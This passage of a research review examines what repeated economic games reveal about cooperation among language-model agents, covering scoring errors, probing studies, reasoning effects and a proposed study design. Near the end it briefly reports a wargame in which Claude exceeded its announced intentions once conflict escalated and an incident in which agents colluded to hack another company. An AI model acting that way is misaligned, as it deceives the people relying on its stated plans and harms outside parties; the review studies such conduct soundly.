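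Longer answers can also distort results when they reach a length limit. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. In 78 percent of its moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi K2, a reasoning model, used all its tokens before giving an answer, and the software recorded the empty reply as a defection. In the original records, cooperation across all models appeared to decline to 76 percent, but among valid answers it stayed between 89 and 95 percent for all 15 rounds.

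Errors like this are a reason to publish and check transcripts, not to stop using games. Han and colleagues also counted unreadable answers as defections, but they allowed up to three attempts and checked each run against a 2 percent limit on such answers. Unreadable answers within that limit are far too few to explain a 64-point swing in Grok's cooperation.

### What produces a choice

Even a correctly recorded move may be poor evidence of what a model has worked out about its opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their repeated 2×2 games, the opponent chose each option with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from earlier rounds.

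The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads information from the numbers inside a network, to estimate the opponent's probabilities just before the model chose. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the models stated when asked. The best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 percent of games. Llama covered only 34 percent of the distance between random and optimal play.

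The probe might have worked out the opponent's strategy itself rather than reading it from the model, so Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the record of moves. It performed nearly as well as the probe, which suggests that the model's internal estimate of the opponent's strategy is little more than a tally of moves. A tally is enough to play well against such an opponent, but the models still failed to use it. When the researchers altered the internal estimate directly, play moved in the expected direction in only about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

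GPT-4 fits this pattern because it did not take turns even though it correctly predicted the other player's moves. So researchers cannot safely infer from a bad move that the model misunderstood its opponent, or from a defection that it expected the opponent to defect.

The prompt allowed only a single letter as an answer, so part of the gap may arise because the models had no room to reason. But adding the internal estimate to the prompt changed the models' choices without consistently raising their payoffs. Whatever causes the gap, another player has to deal with the move the model makes, and games measure that move directly.

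Teo (2026) offers a different explanation in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, arguing that models retrieve a level of play associated with a type of game and stick to it, rather than working out their play from the current state of the game. "Level-k" refers to how many steps ahead a player reasons. For example, if players each pick a number between 0 and 100 and try to guess two-thirds of the average, a player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, chooses 33. One who expects others to choose 33 chooses 22.

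Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' stayed flat or rose on average. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain than when it was known. But when the prompt pointed out the last round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. Its contributions seemed to depend on the type of game and not on the round number.

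"Fixed" is too strong a word for the largest model. When Teo told it what the others contributed on average, it gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in that average, much as people do. Copies of such a player can respond to one another and still contribute the same amount every round. For example, if each gives 5 tokens plus half the others' average, they all settle at 10. The lack of a last-round drop is better evidence for Teo's view, but it may not extend to stronger models. Teo acknowledges Affonso's finding that those models do defect at the end.

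### Models as stand-ins for people

Researchers who want to use models in place of human participants need the models to reproduce human behavior, including its flaws. The most encouraging result comes from *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, by Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025). They gave three small open models 121 one-shot games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona. Without being told to play a particular character, Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 40 percent of its decisions, compared with 48 percent for people, and its cooperation varied across the games much as theirs did.

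The match extends over many combinations of payoffs, which counts against the idea that models' play is merely an accident of wording. But it also depended heavily on the procedure. When Llama gave only the label of its choice, cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared when Cera Palatsi and colleagues had the model reason through the game in steps and used a second model to filter out illogical answers. Even with the full procedure, Mistral 7B cooperated 72 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B stayed close to the Nash equilibrium.

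Matching the human average also doesn't mean matching the variety among people. Some people free-ride and others reciprocate, but copies of one model tend to play in much the same way. Teo found that a higher temperature only increased the variation around that one way of playing. In the guessing game, the largest Qwen model chose 44.44 at every temperature. Combining different models and settings raised the relative spread of guesses from 0.109 to 0.179, near the human value of 0.200, so researchers have to supply some of the variety through their choice of models and settings.

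## What the games can say about cooperation among AI agents

Anyone who chooses an AI agent by how it plays games has to assume that the agent's willingness to cooperate is stable enough to measure and carries over to other work. Researchers have tested both assumptions since 2025, with mixed results.

### Whether a model's willingness to cooperate lasts

Affonso ran the broadest comparison, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. In coordination games the models were much alike. In ten games about cooperation, four of them versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, their cooperation rates ran from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also shifted between generations, in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google:

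| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

These six models played the same games against the same opponents, so the shifts are fairly good evidence that a developer's models do not share one lasting disposition. A company that switched from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a much less cooperative agent. Cooperation fell to an eighth of its earlier rate and defection nearly doubled, so Affonso is mistaken in writing that the new agent would defect 33 times as often.

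The contrast between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret because the two models faced different opponents. The 16 smaller models, including Nano, played one another as well as scripted opponents. The nine frontier models, including Opus, played only scripted opponents, once per condition. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, but in only the first against one that always defects, so its overall cooperation rate depends mostly on its opponents.

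Comparing only the rounds after the other player cooperated is fairer. In those rounds, Opus nearly always cooperated and Nano almost never did, so the difference between them is real. There is weaker evidence for Affonso's suggestion that cooperation grows with capability among Anthropic's models. The small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and the larger Claude models about 70 percent, but only the Haiku models played against other language models, many of which defected.

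The models differed most in the last round. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 percent through round 9, but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100 percent and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that Gemini cooperates for strategic reasons, while Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself.

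Opus's 57 percent cooperation rate in round 10 may just reflect ordinary reciprocity. Over all rounds, Opus cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent defected. If 59 percent of its opponents cooperated in round 9, these rates would give 0.59 × 92.8 + 0.41 × 4.5, or about 57 percent, in round 10. Opus would then have played the last round like any other. A model could do that because it values cooperation or because it fails to reason backward from the end. Affonso concedes that the data cannot rule out the second explanation, which was also a possible reason GPT-4 ignored the last round.

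de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found similar variety in 20-round games against scripted opponents. In the last round, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection. The three models also played a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does, and cooperated almost every time. This suggests that they read the payoffs correctly, although a model that always cooperates would pass the test too.

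All three companies have since released newer models, and comparable results for them do not seem to be out yet. Because rates changed so much between earlier generations, the old figures are a poor guide to the new models.

### Reasoning models in public goods games

Training models to reason at length is one possible cause of such shifts. Two studies from 2025 tested this with the public goods game, which is a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma for groups. Each of N players receives e tokens and puts some number c of them into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by α, which is more than 1 but less than N, and divides it equally. Player i ends up with

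(e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N.

With four players and a pot that doubles, each token contributed returns half a token to every player, including the contributor. The contributor therefore loses half a token, while the group gains one.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a single round of this four-player version, in which a model contributes everything or nothing. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

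| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 96% | o1, 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3, 23% | R1, 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 99% | Same model with extended thinking, 93% |

Models from every developer cooperated less with reasoning than without it, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek's V3 mostly kept its tokens even without reasoning. The Claude comparison isolates reasoning best because it uses one model with reasoning turned on or off, whereas GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training. In the Claude comparison, cooperation dropped by only six points.

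Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 percent with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o had written the steps, and in one trial the last one was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Following such a step would steer a model toward keeping its tokens, so the drop may be partly due to the content of the steps as well as their number.

When the same researchers had groups of four play ten rounds, groups made up only of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups made up only of o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, while o1 contributed somewhat more. A mixed group's outcome therefore depended on how the models adapted to each other, which a single-round cooperation rate doesn't measure.

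*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, an agent could join either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another or a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the original experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting).

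All of those reasoning models came from OpenAI, and two of the five set-ups had only a single run, so the study cannot separate reasoning from other features of OpenAI's training. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Yet agents at the highest setting earned the least of all, at 37 tokens a round. That is less than the 40 that agents get when they contribute nothing and punish nobody, because these agents lost more by punishing one another than they gained by contributing.

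Later work further weakens the link between reasoning and lower cooperation. In *CoopEval* (2026), models with and without reasoning nearly always defected in four social dilemmas that had no repetition, reputation or contracts to support cooperation. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six group games and found that the reasoning versions were no less cooperative on average. Reasoning can lower cooperation, but not reliably across developers or games.

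### People playing an AI

How much two players cooperate also depends on what each expects of the other. Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against GPT-5.2 and 54 others play against each other. The players did not know which round would be the last. People cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds when they could not talk to it, 84 percent when they could chat once before the first round, and 85 percent when they could chat before every round.

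GPT-5.2's behavior hardly changed. It opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of games in every condition, and it rarely defected first. The increase came from the people, who seem to have needed only one conversation to expect cooperation from a partner that would have cooperated anyway. Measuring only GPT-5.2's cooperation rate would not have shown this effect.

With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. This gap is less certain than the effect of chat. The participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster and the others were in Birmingham, and conversations with the AI could last 120 seconds, compared with 40 seconds between people. Those differences could plausibly explain the 8-point gap, but they could hardly explain the 35-point effect of chat.

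Players' estimated strategies also depended on whether their partner was a person or an AI. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, at 40 percent, but did not appear against the AI, where 40 percent cooperated unconditionally. These estimates are uncertain because players rarely defected, which makes the two strategies hard to tell apart. If they are right, people who have chatted with an AI may be easy for a less cooperative AI to exploit.

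### What a 2×2 game leaves out

Real agents also use language with one another. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) reports on five agents that played almost 300,000 games in 15 days on GLEE, a platform for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. The agents combined fixed rules with Claude Sonnet 5, and a rule took over whenever the model gave no valid answer. Results from such a system are better evidence about the whole agent, which is also what a customer would use, than about the model inside it.

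A 2×2 game with an anonymous partner leaves out reputation and changes of partner. When de Melo and colleagues told older models that their partner had a cooperative reputation, the models cooperated 58.5 percent of the time, and 33.4 percent when the reputation was competitive. People cooperate much more with a fixed partner than with a new one each round. But in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the open models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed.

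Two copies of one model will make the same choice if they always give their most probable answer and receive mirror-image prompts. With the payoffs used by Akata and colleagues, each copy then gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, so even a selfish player who knew the choices would match would cooperate. High cooperation between copies is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat other agents.

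An AI agent also usually works for someone. A generous player in a game gives up its own points, but a purchasing agent that makes concessions to a seller spends its client's money, so the same generosity might serve the client poorly.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a repeated game with language, memory and reputation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

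*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports that Claude almost always did what it had announced when stakes were low, but went beyond its stated intentions once the conflict escalated. A test at low stakes would therefore have made it look trustworthy. Deadlines also reversed the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.2. Going by the published win rates, Claude won six of six games without a deadline and two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one.

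There were few of these games, and the deadlines came with different crisis scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. But a story about nuclear rivals may encourage brinkmanship, just as a story about friends encourages compromise, so this result does not show that the models would refuse to concede in an ordinary negotiation.

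People may also not want agents to cooperate. If the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are competing sellers, mutual cooperation can mean keeping prices high at their customers' expense. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents worked together to hack another company. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), some agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to help the group. This behavior would improve their score on a test that measures cooperation rate.

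### From games to realistic tasks

Even for people, researchers dispute the link between behavior in games and everyday conduct. Li and Shirado cite research in which people behaved consistently across such games and their choices correlated with how they treated others in real life. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) casts more doubt on the link, pointing out that people become less generous in the dictator game once they can also take money from the other player.

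A model's choices in a game should at least predict its choices in the same game under another description before they are used to predict its behavior in a different task. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven single-round games without changing the payoffs. They fitted a simple formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, using its choices under some of the descriptions. They then compared the formula's predictions for a new description with those of a formula fitted directly to that description.

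Their measure of the discrepancy runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two formulas work equally well. Behavior carried over worst in the four games about how to treat others (public goods, ultimatum, dictator and trust), where the measure averaged between 0.46 and 0.53, compared with 0.05 for choices between lotteries. The four main models were small or fairly old. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well in three other games, but Dong and colleagues did not report its results for these four games.

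Kumar and colleagues made the most direct comparison between games and work. After the six games, they had the same 41 models analyze scientific data in about 17,000 runs, with four teams sharing one budget. Another language model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. How the models played the games was associated with these scores even after the researchers adjusted for the models' size and their results on three standard benchmarks.

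Some of the associations are positive and others negative, though. Models that put more effort into a coordination game wrote slightly more accurate reports (about 2 points out of 100 for each standard deviation of effort) but less complete ones. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate reports. Someone using games to screen agents would have to know beforehand which kinds of cooperation help with the task.

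The most consistent predictor came from a team production game, in which players take tokens from a shared pool to improve their own part of the work. Models that took more tokens wrote worse reports on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues link this result to conserving resources. But taking few tokens can mean either restraint or a failure to do one's part, because under the published formula the teams succeed if all ten players take 6 tokens and fail if all ten take 5.

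The estimates are probably less certain than they look, because the regression treats 3,473 sets of task results as separate evidence although they come from only 41 models. In a direct experimental check, prompting agents to think about what the others believed made them more cooperative in the games but did not improve the accuracy or quality of their reports. The teams also worked toward a common result, so the tasks tested teamwork more than the temptation to defect.

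Teams can fail without any such temptation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten copies of a model worked on tasks in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50 percent of the best possible result and the stronger o3 only 17 percent, so capability does not guarantee teamwork. Across eight models, the correlation between capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, it would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so whether the two are related remains open.

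### A study that would meet the objections

A better study would give every model the same opponents. It could use 40 or more models, with several generations from each developer, and the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 8, 5, 10 and 0. Each model would play a copy of itself, a fixed set of other models, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. It would also play an opponent that defects once and then plays tit-for-tat. A model that kept defecting in response to that first defection would lose points.

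The games would also vary in length, with models playing single rounds, games of ten rounds, and games that continue after each round with probability 0.2 or 0.8. With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if that probability is at least 0.4, so a model that takes the future into account should cooperate more at 0.8 than at 0.2. In half of the ten-round games, the prompt for the last round would point out that nobody can respond to this move. If a model still cooperates, it has not simply overlooked the end of the game, but if it switches to defecting, it may have overlooked the end until then or taken the reminder as a hint to defect.

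Researchers would write each game in 20 ways, with different labels, stories and payoff scales, and sample repeatedly from each. Suppose that models cooperate in round 1 half of the time on average, and that the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation σ of 0.2. With W wordings and n games for each, the standard error of the estimated average is

√(σ²/W + (0.25 − σ²)/(Wn)).

Two hundred games with a single wording give a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Spreading the same number of games over 20 wordings reduces it to about 5.5 points, so adding new wordings reduces the error far more than repeating old ones. Stories would need separate analysis because they can change what a sensible player expects.

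Besides the cooperation rate, the researchers would report how the agents played in each round, how they responded to cooperation and defection, and the estimated mix of strategies. They would publish the transcripts and count unreadable answers separately from defections.

Researchers could then test the models on work where the agents' interests conflict. In one task, two agents with different users could complete ten programming jobs on a shared computing budget. An agent that took more than half the budget would speed up its own job and delay the other's. In another task, two agents could set prices for competing shops, where cooperation would harm the customers. A good agent would share the computing budget but compete on price.

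The researchers would run these tasks on the models of every developer except one, and register predictions for that developer's models before testing them. They would repeat this for each developer and compare the errors with those of predictions based only on model size and ordinary benchmark scores. If adding the game results did not reduce the errors, a customer would have little reason to consider those results when choosing an agent.
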